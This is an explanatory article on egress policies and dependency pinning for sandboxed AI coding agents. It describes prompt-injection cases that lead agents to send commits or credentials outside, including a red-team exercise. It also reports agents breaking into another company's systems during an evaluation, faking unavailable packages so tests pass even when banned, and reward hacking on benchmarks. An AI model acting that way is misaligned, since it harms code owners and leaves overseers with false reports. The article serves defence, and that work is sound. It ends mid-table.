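# Network egress policy for AI coding agents: downloading dependencies without letting data out

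## Why agents need the network and what can leave through it

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work. Given a request such as "fix this bug", it reads and edits the project's files, runs the build and the tests, and returns a proposed change. The commands run inside a sandbox, which is a container, a virtual machine or a set of operating-system restrictions that limits what they can access. Most projects depend on packages written by other people and distributed over the internet by public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript), so the sandbox usually needs a connection before any work can start.

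Egress is the network traffic that leaves the sandbox, and an egress policy sets what may leave, when, and to which destinations. The policy is necessary because the connection that fetches a package can also be used for exfiltration, which means sending source code or a password to a place its owner never approved.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The agent program sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, typically a shell command. The program runs any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final message. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

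The output of every command the agent runs becomes input to the model. When the agent prints a README file, text written by a stranger enters the same prompt as the user's instructions.

The loop itself also needs the network, and the sandbox's settings don't govern that access. Each query to the model is a web request to the provider's server. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) keeps its connection to the Anthropic API even when the user sets network access to "None", so that setting cuts off only the commands the agent runs. Add-on tools are another gap. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox applies only to its built-in shell tool, and that tools from MCP servers (plug-ins that connect an agent to outside services) have to enforce their own limits. An agent with a locked-down shell could still send data out by email if the user connects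 it to a mailbox.

### One task, from clone to pull request

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a company's private web application, working in a hosted sandbox like the one OpenAI's *Cloud environments* describes. The service creates a container and checks out the repository, which requires a connection to a code host such as GitHub and a credential that the host accepts. Anthropic keeps the user's real GitHub token outside the virtual machine. The git program inside holds a limited credential, and an intermediary server called a proxy swaps it for the real token on the way out.

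A setup script then installs the dependencies. It contacts the package registries, and often a Linux distribution's servers for system libraries, so this step fails under Anthropic's "None" setting. Private packages also require a registry token. In the forum post *Support Secrets in Cloud Agent Environment Setup Script*, a user of Cursor, another coding agent, reported being unable to install private npm packages during setup because the token was missing there. The install worked only when the agent ran it, which put the token within the agent's reach. Everything up to this point is the setup phase, and the agent phase begins when the model starts choosing commands.

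The build and the tests may need something new from outside, though ideally they wouldn't. A build tool may fetch a plug-in halfway through, the tests may need a database whose container image comes from Docker Hub, or the agent may find that its fix needs one more package. Some tests call live services. In the OpenAI forum thread *Codex internet access not working*, a user has end-to-end tests that call the API of Alpaca, an outside trading service. In another thread, *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, the user's program calls several language models whenever it runs, so its API keys have to stay available for the lifetime of the container.

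Finally, the agent sends its change back to the code host as a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can review before merging it. This requires write access, which vendors restrict. For example, Anthropic's proxy accepts pushes only to the session's current working branch.

Cloning the repository and opening the pull request involve one known host. Installing dependencies requires access to the widest range of public servers, but most of it can happen before the model chooses any commands. Tests are harder to handle because any network access they need must be available while the agent is in control.

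### What a sandbox holds that is worth stealing

A coding agent needs access to the private source code it works on, and there is usually other sensitive data nearby. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists the API tokens that developers keep in `.env` files and the SSH keys that give access to other machines. A thief with a registry token can read a company's private packages and, if the token also allows publishing, ship an altered package to everyone who installs it. Cloud keys may give access to storage and servers.

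*State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, a report by GitGuardian, a company that scans code for leaked credentials, found that internal repositories are roughly six times as likely as public ones to contain hardcoded secrets. The company also analysed the secrets stolen by Shai-Hulud 2, a wave of credential-stealing packages from November 2025. The 6,943 compromised machines held 294,842 occurrences of 33,185 unique secrets, or about 42 occurrences per machine. These machines are not a random sample, since they are the ones the malware reached. But 59% of them were CI/CD runners, the automated servers that build and test code, which resemble an agent's sandbox much more closely than laptops do.

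Customer data gets into an agent's workspace through test fixtures, the sample records that tests run against. These records should be made up, but *Personal Data Breaches*, guidance from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), notes that some developers still debug with real personal data and that organisations commonly relax their safeguards in the environments where this happens.

Vendors have removed some of this data from the agent's reach. OpenAI's cloud service deletes configured secrets before the agent phase, but ordinary environment variables stay for the whole task. Anthropic's service had no dedicated secrets store as of July 2026. Anthropic tells users in its documentation to keep credentials out of environment variables, because any command that Claude runs can read them.

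### Three conditions for a leak

Prompt injection occurs when an agent follows instructions in material it reads as if its user had written them. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term, reduces the danger to three conditions in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025): the agent reads untrusted text, has access to private data, and can communicate with the outside. When all three hold, an attacker who controls the text can make the agent send them the data. The attack works because a model receives everything as one sequence of tokens and cannot reliably tell who wrote which instructions. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) gives the same explanation for coding assistants, where injected text leads the assistant to run commands with the developer's privileges.

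OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives an example in which a user asks Codex to fix a GitHub issue. An issue is a bug report, and on a public project almost anyone can file one. This report describes an error in a script and includes a request to run the script and provide the output. Developers routinely run scripts to reproduce bugs, but this one sends the latest commit to an outside server. OpenAI describes the loss as the commit message, although the script as printed would also send the changed lines of code. For that reason, Willison's *Codex agent internet access* describes the loss as the most recent commit.

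Here, the issue contains the untrusted text, the repository holds the private data, and the open web connection is the way out. Without that connection, the script stops with a network error, however the model interpreted the request.

OpenAI's page says that Codex will run the script. The Chinese edition as of September 2026, OpenAI's *智能体互联网访问*, keeps the example but says only that a leak may follow if the agent complies. *GitInject* (2026), which tested agents in automated build pipelines, found that leading models increasingly resist direct instructions in issues and pull requests, but three of the five attacks of this type still worked in some configuration. One attack succeeded against a Codex workflow but failed against a Claude workflow. A Gemini workflow never wrote the credential to disk, so the attack had nothing to find there, regardless of the model's judgement.

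Willison argues against relying on resistance to injection because an attacker can rephrase without limit, so a filter that catches 95% of attempts still fails. OpenAI also plans for injections that convince the agent, by checking what is about to be sent to a third party. InfoQ (2026) reports a red-team exercise in which a phishing attack led an Anthropic employee to give Claude Code a plausible-looking instruction to retrieve cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the authorised user, better resistance to injected text would not have prevented the leak.

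A coding agent's job requires access to private data, and untrusted text is very hard for it to avoid. NVIDIA lists pull requests, git histories and the instruction files that a repository provides for agents among the sources of such text. Administrators have the most direct control over the agent's ability to send data out. Blocking its outbound access also reduces its exposure to untrusted text, because an agent that cannot browse meets fewer hostile pages, according to a talk summary from the AI Engineer World's Fair.

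### Three sources of harm

*Beyond the Payload* (2026), a study of poisoned repositories, calls exfiltration the most prevalent threat to deployed coding agents.

The attacks in *Beyond the Payload* all start with content that someone planted for the agent to find. Data can also leave without any injected instruction.

A malicious package can steal data without manipulating the model. It is ordinary malware that often tries to steal credentials, and it can run as early as installation (the next section covers install-time code). Shai-Hulud 2 sent what it stole to GitHub repositories that it created with its victims' own tokens, and most development sandboxes have to allow GitHub. In OpenAI's cloud service, the setup phase has both an open network and the configured secrets, so closing the network when the agent starts is too late to stop a package that steals during installation.

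An agent can also go beyond its task with no attacker involved. For example, it might post a log containing an access token to a public debugging site. GitHub lists accidental leaks alongside malicious ones in its documentation on the risks of its Copilot cloud agent. More seriously, in July 2026 agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into another company's systems, an incident described in the section on package mirrors.

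Egress policy applies to all of these because it acts on the connection. It can block a request without anyone having to work out whether an injected instruction, a malicious package or the model's own misjudgement caused it.

A network egress policy doesn't stop data from leaving by an approved route, and the main such route is the pull request. If a reviewer merges bad code, it will later run in production, with access to production's network and keys and outside the sandbox's rules. GitHub requires a human to review and merge each of the agent's pull requests, and it runs automated scans for vulnerabilities and secrets. GitGuardian found secrets in 3.2% of public commits made with Claude Code's help, against a baseline of 1.5%, though it warns against reading the gap as a simple failure of the tool, since developers decide what to accept and push. Anthropic's deployment guidance cautions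 that an agent with broad credentials for a permitted domain may also be able to move data out through that domain. Network rules need file restrictions too, because, as Anthropic writes of Claude Code's sandbox, an agent that can alter the wrong files can escape and regain network access.

### A download also sends something

A policy can't permit downloads and forbid all uploads, because a program has to send a request to download anything. The server receives the request's address, which can be long and carry parameters, and its headers, which describe the client and may contain a login token. Even an innocent install reveals to the registry which packages and versions a project uses.

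OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how an attacker can induce an agent to load a URL containing private data, then read the data in the server's log. Loading an image is enough, and the user may notice nothing. Limiting request types, which a later section evaluates, narrows this channel but doesn't close it, because even a plain read request has a URL. Looking up the numeric address for a domain name also sends a small message outside, so NVIDIA recommends restricting lookups to designated resolvers. Tests can miss such leaks. *Beyond the Payload*, for example, counts an attack as successful when a planted secret appears in the body of a request, so a secret in the URL would not register.

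### The trade-off and the options

Every destination that a policy opens lets more builds and tests succeed, and adds a possible route out. Closing destinations has a price in quality as well as convenience, because the agent checks its own work by running the tests, and an agent that cannot run them hands over code that nobody has tried. The available policies strike the balance at different points:

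- **Full access:** commands in the sandbox may contact any address at any time.
- **No access:** commands may contact nothing, so everything the build needs has to be in the sandbox beforehand.
- **Phase-gated access:** the network is open while the setup script installs dependencies and closes before the agent starts, which OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* gives as the default for Codex in the cloud.
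- **Domain allowlist:** commands may contact only the destinations on a list, as under the "Trusted" level that Anthropic's cloud sessions use by default.
- **Internal package mirror:** the sandbox gets its packages from a server inside the organisation, which fetches them from the public registries and stores them.
- **Delegated policy:** the agent program applies no network restriction itself and relies on the surrounding container to do so.

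## Pinning dependencies so that builds and tests can run offline

The less a build downloads while it runs, the more of the network an egress policy can block. If everything the build needs is already on disk, the administrator can cut the connection and the agent can still run the tests. This requires recording the exact version of each dependency the project uses, which is called pinning, and downloading those versions in advance.

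### Offline, hermetic and reproducible builds

An offline build is one that succeeds with the network off, which is all an egress policy strictly requires. Build engineers also use two stricter terms that people often confuse with "offline build".

Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate its outputs bit for bit. The environment usually includes the dependencies and their versions. The outputs include executables and packages, but not logs. To check that a build is reproducible, two parties build separately and compare the hashes of their outputs.

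A hermetic build uses only inputs declared in advance and fetches nothing else while it runs. According to *Future directions* from SLSA, a framework that grades how well software producers protect their builds, hermetic builds "guarantee that no extraneous dependencies are used".

A build can be hermetic without being reproducible. For example, a project might declare every input but pack the result into a zip archive as its last step. The archive stores each file's timestamp, so two runs a minute apart produce different bytes. Tweag's *How to keep a Bazel project hermetic?* (2022) gives archive creation as a typical step that causes this.

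An offline build may not be hermetic. Tweag warns that some Python and JavaScript packages contain C code, which the installer may compile with whichever compiler and system libraries it finds on the machine. This works offline if the packages are already on disk, but it fails in a sandbox that has no compiler, or produces a slightly different program where the compiler is newer. A build that downloads an undeclared data file can stay reproducible for years, as long as the server keeps returning the same bytes, and then break when the administrator blocks network access.

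Cutting the network connection is a good way to find undeclared downloads but a poor way to find other problems. VirtusLab's *2.3 Hermeticity & Sandboxing*, a chapter of a handbook on the build tool Bazel, makes a similar point about sandboxes, which can expose undeclared inputs but not output that varies from run to run.

A supplier's package can meet the highest current SLSA build level even if its build downloads files without restriction. The first draft of the framework had a top level, "SLSA 4", that required pinned dependencies, hermetic builds and reproducible builds. The current version is 1.2, according to the banner on SLSA's working draft, and SLSA's *Build* track stops at level 3. Level 1 requires provenance (a record of how the package was built), level 2 requires signed provenance from a hosted build platform, and level 3 requires a hardened platform. Version 1.2 mentions the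 old requirements only as things that "may or may not be part of a future Build L4".

### How a version range becomes a set of packages

Most projects name their dependencies loosely. A JavaScript project's `package.json` might ask for a web framework at `^4.2.0`, which means version 4.2.0 or anything later that is below 5.0.0. When a developer runs `npm install` without a lockfile, the package manager works roughly like this:

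1. It asks the registry which versions of the framework exist.
2. It picks one that fits the range, normally the newest, say 4.6.1.
3. It reads the dependencies of 4.6.1, which are ranges too, and repeats the first two steps for each of them, and then for their dependencies.
4. If two packages want incompatible versions of a third, npm can install both copies side by side. Python's pip can install only one, so it goes back and tries other versions until everything fits.
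5. It downloads the chosen archives and unpacks them.

The set of pinned packages is much larger than the set requested. Willison (2026) ran pip's new `lock` command on two packages, `datasette` and `llm`, and it produced a 519-line lockfile.

The result also depends on when the command runs. If the framework's maintainers publish 4.6.2 overnight, the same command on the same source code installs something different in the morning. This is a bigger problem with a coding agent, because a test broken by the new version looks just like a test the agent broke, and the agent may start changing code that was fine. The same command can also install a new malicious release if its version number is within the allowed range.

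Go avoids much of the drift. The versions in a project's `go.mod` file are minimums, and the `go` command chooses the lowest versions that satisfy all of them, so a new upstream release doesn't change an existing build on its own.

A lockfile stores the outcome of steps 1 to 4: the exact version of every package, including indirect dependencies, and usually a cryptographic hash of each archive. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and changing a single byte of the file changes the hash. The next install skips version selection, downloads the listed archives and rejects any whose hash doesn't match.

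### Locked installs in pip, npm and Go

These tools differ in what they refuse to do, and several of the protective settings are off by default.

In Python, the main setting is pip's hash-checking mode. Without it, pip does nothing to protect against remote tampering, according to *Secure installs* by PyPA, the group that maintains pip. With `--require-hashes`, the requirements file must list an exact version and a hash for every package, including indirect dependencies, and pip stops with an error if any package is missing from the file. The rule has no exceptions because an attacker could get code in through a single unhashed package. Pip doesn't accept the hash in PyPI's download link as a substitute, since it comes from the same place as the package.

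Version 26.2 of pip added an exception, `--no-require-hashes`, which makes pip check only the packages that have hashes. PyPA intends it for projects that mix hashed packages with local directories or version-control links. A reviewer who finds it in a sandbox's setup script should ask why it is there. PyPA also warns against installing the project itself with old commands such as `python setup.py install`, which download any dependencies missing from the requirements file without checking them.

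Python also has a standard lockfile format, `pylock.toml`. Until this year, uv was the only installer that could use it. InfoQ (2026) reports that pip 26.1 can use it too, though this feature is still experimental.

For JavaScript, the command to put in a setup script is `npm ci` rather than `npm install`. According to npm's documentation, `npm ci` requires a lockfile, exits with an error if the lockfile doesn't match `package.json`, deletes any packages already installed, and never writes to either file. It also can't add a package, so an agent adding a dependency has to use `npm install`. This changes the lockfile, so a reviewer can see the addition in the pull request and question it.

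A hash in a project's lockfile (`go.sum`) protects only later installs, so Go also checks the first download. When `go.sum` has no entry for a module, the `go` command by default looks up the module's hash in the checksum database, a public log run by Google, and compares the two hashes. The log is stored as a Merkle tree, a data structure that lets independent auditors verify that nobody has rewritten old entries. If a server sent one company a doctored copy of a public module, the copy's hash would not match the one in the log. The lookup sends the full module path to Google, so companies exempt their private modules with the `GOPRIVATE` setting, and Go then accepts the first copy of those modules unverified.

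Go also supports vendoring, in which a project keeps copies of its dependencies in its own repository. `go mod vendor` copies every package the project needs for building and testing into a `vendor` directory. `go build` and `go test` then read from that directory and use neither the network nor the local cache. This is about the simplest way to run tests offline in any of these languages. However, `go mod tidy` and `go mod download` still contact servers if the agent runs them.

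### Fetching and building as separate steps in Nix and Bazel

Nix and Bazel are build tools that put downloads and compilation into different steps, with different permissions.

Nix runs ordinary build steps in a sandbox without network access by default, according to MyNixOS's *nix.settings.sandbox*, although a "relaxed" setting lets individual steps opt out. Nix's *Content-addressing derivation outputs* explains that a step that has to download something gets network access only if its author states the hash of the result beforehand. Nix runs the step, hashes the result, and fails the build if the two hashes differ. If a source archive moves to another server, the author changes the address and keeps the hash, and nothing that depends on the archive needs rebuilding.

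Nix's documentation calls the arrangement "carefully controlled impurity". The download step can pass only a file whose contents the author has already fixed to later steps. This protects the build from altered downloads, but it doesn't prevent the step from sending data out, because the step has a working connection during the download and the hash checks only the resulting file. An agent that can edit the build files can write such a step itself, so a company that uses Nix still needs an egress rule outside it.

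The build tool Bazel fetches external code through repository rules and builds it in separate actions. A typical rule specifies an archive's URL and its SHA-256 hash, which Bazel also uses as the key for storing the file in its cache. VirtusLab's *4.9.2 Archive Downloads & Integrity* describes how Bazel checks this cache first and downloads only what is missing, so a sandbox with a full cache can resolve these archives without a connection.

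Bazel enforces this separation less strictly than Nix. VirtusLab's *3.2.6 Hermeticity Settings* points out that Bazel's sandboxed actions can use the network by default, so a compile step can download an undeclared file and still succeed. The option `--sandbox_default_allow_network=false` blocks network access by default. Repository rules are even less restricted, because they run directly on the host while Bazel resolves external dependencies, and they can execute programs or download files without a hash. VirtusLab's *2.3.1 Hermeticity* treats both as red flags in an audit.

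### A worked example in Python

A small program that converts prices between currencies might use `requests` to fetch exchange rates, `pytest` to run its tests and `flit-core` to build its package. If its README lists the install command `pip install requests pytest`, each install gets the newest versions available that day.

The maintainer first lists the three direct dependencies in a file called `requirements.in`. The rest takes five commands:

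```
# Network open, whenever the maintainer updates dependencies
pip-compile --generate-hashes requirements.in

# Network open, in the setup phase
python -m pip download --require-hashes --only-binary :all: \
    -r requirements.txt -d wheelhouse

# Network closed
python -m pip install --no-index --find-links wheelhouse \
    --require-hashes -r requirements.txt
python -m pip install --no-index --no-deps --no-build-isolation -e .
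python -m pytest
```

PyPA's *Repeatable Installs* recommends pip-tools for managing requirements files. The pip-tools command `pip-compile` works out the full set of packages and writes it, with hashes, to `requirements.txt`, which the maintainer commits.

The second command fills a directory with wheels, which are ready-to-install packages. PyPA's guide builds this "wheelhouse" with `pip wheel`, which also compiles packages that have no ready-made wheel. Downloading instead keeps the archives exactly as the lockfile describes them, so pip can check the hashes again at install time. Wheels are often specific to an operating system and processor, so the download should run in the same container image as the tests.

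With the network closed, `--no-index` stops pip from looking for packages on PyPI. If a package is missing from the wheelhouse, the install fails immediately and pip reports which one. People often get stuck on the fourth command, which installs the project itself, because by default pip creates a fresh, empty environment for the build and tries to download the packaging tool again, even though it is already installed. `--no-build-isolation` makes pip use the installed copy.

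Suppose all the tests now pass except one, which fetches today's dollar price from the exchange-rate service. The maintainer saves a sample reply in the repository and changes the test to read the saved reply instead of calling `requests`. A second version of the test, marked `live`, still calls the real service. It runs in the company's ordinary test pipeline, where no model chooses the commands. In the agent's sandbox, `pytest -m "not live"` skips it. A hosted service may also save the sandbox after setup and reuse it for later tasks, which the section on phase-gated access covers.

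### What usually still needs the network

A complete lockfile covers only what the package manager installs. Much of what breaks when the network closes comes from somewhere else:

- **Browser binaries.** Playwright and similar tools test web pages in a real browser, which a separate command downloads after the package itself. That command belongs in the setup phase, and the tool's version needs a pin because each release expects a particular browser build.
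- **Model weights and datasets.** Machine-learning libraries commonly download a model the first time the code loads it by name. The setup script can fetch a fixed revision beforehand, and Hugging Face's libraries have an offline switch that stops them from checking for a newer one.
- **Compilers and headers.** npm packages with C or C++ code often compile through a tool called node-gyp, which downloads Node's header files first. The `go` command may download a newer version of Go if `go.mod` asks for one.
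- **Git dependencies.** A project can point at a git repository instead of a registry release, and the install then contacts a code host. npm 12, released in July 2026, refuses these by default. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) says that such a dependency could bring a configuration file that replaced the git program with another one, and so run code even when the user had switched install scripts off.
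- **Housekeeping traffic.** `npm ci` submits an audit report about the project's packages to the registry unless someone turns the `audit` setting off.
- **Tests that call live services.** Tests like those against the Alpaca trading API in the previous section need recorded replies or a local stand-in. A test database needs its container image in place before the network closes.

The quickest way to find what a build still downloads is to run the whole build offline and read the errors. Bazel's documentation suggests doing this in a container that has only the source tree and an explicit list of tools, which also exposes anything else the build was using from a developer's laptop. Bazel also records its network requests, and Tweag's *Making Bazel builds more reliable* (2026) shows how to extract a list of external resources from that record.

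Some test suites skip tests when they can't connect and then report success. Comparing the number of tests that ran with and without the network catches this.

### What a hash does not prove

A matching hash shows that the archive is the one the lockfile's author downloaded. With Go's checksum database, it also shows that everyone else got the same archive. If the archive was malicious from the start, the hash will still match, and every machine will get the malware.

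In the November 2025 Shai-Hulud 2 campaign, whose stolen secrets GitGuardian analysed, attackers published altered versions of real npm packages through compromised maintainer accounts. The altered packages had a preinstall script, which npm at the time ran automatically during installation, so the theft began before anyone imported the package or ran a test. The registry treated these versions as ordinary releases, and their hashes were valid.

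A project that ran `npm ci` with a lockfile from the week before never received the bad versions. But if a project refreshed its lockfile while they were available, the lockfile recorded them, hashes included, and every sandbox that installed from it ran the script. The registry's later removal of the packages stopped new downloads but didn't affect copies that companies had already saved in a wheelhouse or a cached container image, so responding to this kind of incident means searching stored copies as well as lockfiles.

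Pinning therefore narrows the period of risk to when someone updates the lockfile. Two other settings affect that update by controlling whether a package can run code during installation and how old a version must be before the package manager will select it.

### Install scripts

Packages run scripts at install time for ordinary reasons, mostly to compile C code or download a binary. npm 12, announced in GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), no longer runs these scripts for dependencies unless the project allows it. It also blocks the compilation that node-gyp would otherwise start automatically. Developers list the pending scripts with `npm approve-scripts --allow-scripts-pending`, approve the ones they trust, and commit the resulting list in `package.json`. Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, connects the change to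 the past year's attacks on npm. The package manager pnpm had made the same change in January 2025, according to Robert, who also notes that a project's own scripts still run.

By default, npm 12 skips an unapproved script with a warning and continues the install. The missing component may later cause a test failure that is hard to explain if the agent missed the warning. npm's `strict-allow-scripts` setting makes the install fail instead. An agent can also edit the list of approved scripts in `package.json`, so reviewers should treat a change to that list like a change to the lockfile.

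Python's equivalent is the source distribution, which pip has to build locally by running the package's own code. The `--only-binary :all:` option in the worked example stops pip from using source distributions.

Blocking install scripts delays a malicious package's code but doesn't stop it, because the code still runs when a test imports the package. If no dependency code runs until the agent phase, then in a service such as OpenAI's it first runs after the configured secrets have been removed and the network connection has been closed. Approved install scripts still run during setup, when the secrets and the network are both available, so the approval list should be short. For the same reason, the setup script shouldn't import the packages or run the tests, even to check the installation.

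### Package age limits

Attackers who take over a maintainer's account rely on automated tools to install the malicious version before anyone inspects it. A package age limit, often called a cooldown, makes the package manager ignore versions younger than, for example, seven days. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) cites William Woodruff's analysis of ten supply-chain attacks. In eight of them, the attackers had a window of less than a week, so a seven-day limit would have protected users from most of the ten. Ten attacks is a small sample, and a limit works only if somebody, usually a security company that scans new releases, finds the problem during the wait.

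Nesbitt counts five JavaScript package managers that added the setting within six months, and Python's three main installers now have it too. Go's command-line tool doesn't, and he found no discussion of the idea for Maven or Gradle, which most Java projects use. Robert reports that pnpm has applied a 24-hour wait by default since April 2026, while npm's limit is off by default.

The setting takes either a duration or a date. A duration, such as seven days, is used for security. It blocks anything published more recently than that, so the set of allowed packages changes daily. A date, such as 1 September, blocks anything published after it, so an install six months later should select the same versions. This makes a date a rough substitute for a lockfile in a project that has none. pip and uv accept both forms, but pnpm and Yarn accept only durations.

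An age limit applies when the package manager chooses versions, so it complements a lockfile but doesn't replace it. Ruby's Bundler, for example, doesn't apply the limit to versions already in the lockfile. The limit helps most when an agent adds an unplanned package, which has no lockfile entry yet. But the agent can usually change the setting as easily as a developer can, so a rule that has to hold should be enforced on a server the agent can't edit, such as a package mirror.

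### What pinning costs

When a maintainer fixes a vulnerability, projects without a lockfile get the fix at their next install, but a pinned project keeps the vulnerable version until someone updates the lockfile. An age limit on new releases delays the fix further. The old version may do little harm in a sandbox with no network, but the same lockfile usually goes to production with the merged code.

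GitHub's Dependabot, which opens pull requests to update dependencies, now waits three days by default before proposing a new version, but it proposes security updates at once. For those updates, it also switches off pnpm's and Yarn's own minimum-age limits, which could otherwise block the fix. Bundler doesn't make this exception automatically, so a developer who needs an urgent fix has to set the limit to zero by hand. Snyk's update tool waits 21 days before it proposes an automatic upgrade, and users can't change that delay.

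Offline builds and tests also need upkeep. Each platform may need its own wheels and hashes. Vendored code clutters pull requests with third-party changes. PyPA presents hash-checking as a way to avoid that clutter and the work of running a private package server, but it acknowledges that hashes alone don't help when PyPI is down. Recorded replies also go out of date. If the exchange-rate service changes its format, the offline test will keep passing against the old reply, and only the `live` version will detect the change.

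Updating a lockfile always requires network access, and it is when a malicious release can enter. A company can run updates in a separate job that has no agent and no production credentials, and have a person review the new lockfile before any sandbox installs from it. This may take a few minutes a week for a small project. A large JavaScript application with hundreds of indirect dependencies will produce more changes than anyone can read closely, so the company has to rely mainly on the age limit and the script block.

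## Full internet access and no internet access

Full access and no access are the two simplest policies, because neither needs a list of destinations or a decision about timing.

### The case for full access

Full access needs no configuration. If a test fails because a package is missing, the agent installs the package and runs the test again. *ICAE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole projects, relies on agents being able to install packages this way. It gives the agent root access and tells it to install whatever is missing with apt, pip, npm or several other tools, and not to assume that the project has declared its dependencies.

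The agent can also read current documentation. If its model was trained before July 2026, the training data won't cover npm 12's default of skipping install scripts, and the agent may misinterpret the resulting error. According to *BeyondSWE* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that need outside knowledge, tools such as Codex and Claude Code increasingly include web search. The contribution of search is hard to isolate because each vendor combines it with its own prompts, models and tool rules.

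Full access can also hide mistakes. If an agent installs a package by hand and forgets to declare it, the tests pass in its sandbox but fail wherever that package is missing. *ICAE-Bench* guards against this by running the final tests in a fresh container, without the agent's installs, where network access isn't guaranteed. A company gets much the same check by running the tests in its normal pipeline from the committed lockfile.

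### Cursor's default

Cursor's cloud agents have internet access by default, according to Cursor's *Security & Network* (April edition) and *Secrets & Network* (as of September 2026). According to both editions, an attacker could use prompt injection to make a cloud agent upload code to a malicious website, because cloud agents run every terminal command automatically. Cursor's foreground agent needs the user's approval for each command.

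GitHub, by contrast, turns on Copilot's firewall by default to reduce the risk of leaks. Codex in the cloud starts its agent phase offline. To get full access, a user has to switch the network on and select OpenAI's "All (unrestricted)" option, which corresponds to the `allow-all` policy in Docker's sandboxes.

A Cursor administrator can set a stricter default for the team, but each user's setting overrides it unless the administrator locks the policy. Only Enterprise customers can lock it. On other plans, a saved environment with its own network mode gives firmer control, since that mode applies to every agent that uses the environment.

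Cursor hides "runtime secrets" from the model by replacing them with a placeholder in command output, transcripts and commits. But the real values remain in environment variables, so a command can send them out without the model seeing them. Cursor's "build secrets" are safer on an open network because they are available only while Docker builds the environment.

### When full access is defensible

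Full internet access is reasonable when the code is public, the sandbox holds no secrets, and someone deletes the sandbox afterwards. An attacker who succeeds with a prompt injection then has little to steal. Reproducing a public bug or trying out an open-source library often meets these conditions, but each condition is easy to get wrong.

A public project can have private data, such as an unpublished security fix or a token that can push to the repository. Either the service has to keep that token outside the sandbox, as Anthropic's does, or a person has to push the change.

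Machines rented from a cloud provider can often obtain credentials from a special metadata address, even if nobody put any in the sandbox. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project that trains coding agents, blocks this address and tests the block by having every sandbox try to connect to it at startup. If the connection succeeds, the run fails. A sandbox inside a company's network may also reach internal servers that don't require a password, so "full access" should mean access to the public internet only.

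Deleting the sandbox may not remove a malicious package. Cursor keeps snapshots of a virtual machine's disk so that later agents can start faster. If an agent installs the package before the service takes a snapshot, the package may still be there for the next task. Snapshots expire after 90 days without use, and users can't delete them on demand.

Even when all three conditions hold, they protect only the owner of the code, because an agent with full internet access can still attack somebody else's server.

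### What works without a network

Without internet access, a malicious package or an injected instruction cannot send data out directly, and nobody has to maintain a list of allowed destinations. The agent can still read and edit files, compile the code, and run any test whose dependencies are already installed.

OpenAI's "Off" setting blocks internet access completely, but Cursor's strictest mode still leaves Cursor's own services and the code hosts reachable. Access to code hosts matters because the Shai-Hulud 2 malware sent its stolen data to GitHub.

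How much an agent can do offline depends on the task. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from open-source Python projects, with each project's dependencies already in the container. When Liu and colleagues blocked outbound traffic, they had to drop nine tasks because the projects' tests contact live services. Some of these tests post files to a public test server, and others check links in documentation. These tests timed out in every offline run, regardless of what the agent had written.

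Terminal-Bench 2.1 is much less suited to offline work. Its 89 command-line tasks include building old software and setting up servers, and *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) found that the reference solutions for 36 of them download something. In the *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026), agents fixing bugs in SWE-bench Pro had no network access except the connection to the model, while agents doing command-line work in Terminal-Bench could download through mirrors.

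Blocking internet access works well for maintaining a project with pinned dependencies but poorly for work on an empty machine. If a task needs a new package, the agent should declare it, report that it couldn't run the tests, and leave the download to a person or a separate job.

### What agents do when an install fails

Agents often fake a missing package instead of reporting the problem. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, a student report from Uppsala University, Matter (2026) gave agents small Python projects that required a package they couldn't obtain, such as one on a private server. The tests could pass only if the agent cheated, and it usually did so by writing a stand-in for the package.

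In runs of the setup agent SetupX with the model Qwen3.5 Plus, all 16 cheated when the prompt had no rule against it. When the prompt explicitly banned it, 15 of 24 still did. Some agents mentioned the ban and then wrote the package anyway, and one called this "the expected environment setup". SetupX and another agent program, Repo2Run, recorded most of the faked setups as successful.

These experiments allowed internet access, and only the one package was unavailable. In an offline sandbox, an agent faces the same choice with every package that wasn't preinstalled.

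Matter then built a simpler agent to test remedies on two models, with 16 runs per model and condition:

| What the agent received | Qwen3.5-Plus: runs that cheated | GPT-5.6 Luna: runs that cheated |
|---|---|---|
| No rule and no reporting tool | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| A reporting tool only | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| An explicit ban in the prompt | 3 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| The ban and a reporting tool that ends the run | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

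With only the ban, the 13 Qwen runs that didn't cheat continued to the 60-step limit. A reporting tool that ended the run gave the agent a way to stop. The agents set up a solvable control project in every run, so the ban didn't make them give up too easily.

Repo2Run reminds the agent after every step to pass the tests, and the remedy worked there only after Matter replaced the prompt and removed that reminder. The samples are small and cover only two models and two unobtainable packages, but instructions for an offline sandbox can easily follow the same pattern. They should explicitly forbid stand-ins for missing packages and state that "I could not install this" is an acceptable result. Reviewers should also look for new files named after a third-party package, since passing tests won't reveal a stand-in.

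### The SWE-bench Pro comparison

The 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro come from real repositories, and the fixes for many of the bugs are on the public web. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (June 2026), Jain compared scores in Cursor's standard test environment with scores in a stricter one, which replaced each project's git history with a single commit and blocked all network traffic except to package registries.

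| Model | SWE-bench Pro, standard → strict | SWE-bench Multilingual, standard → strict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum effort | 87.1% → 73.0% | 91.2% → 82.0% |
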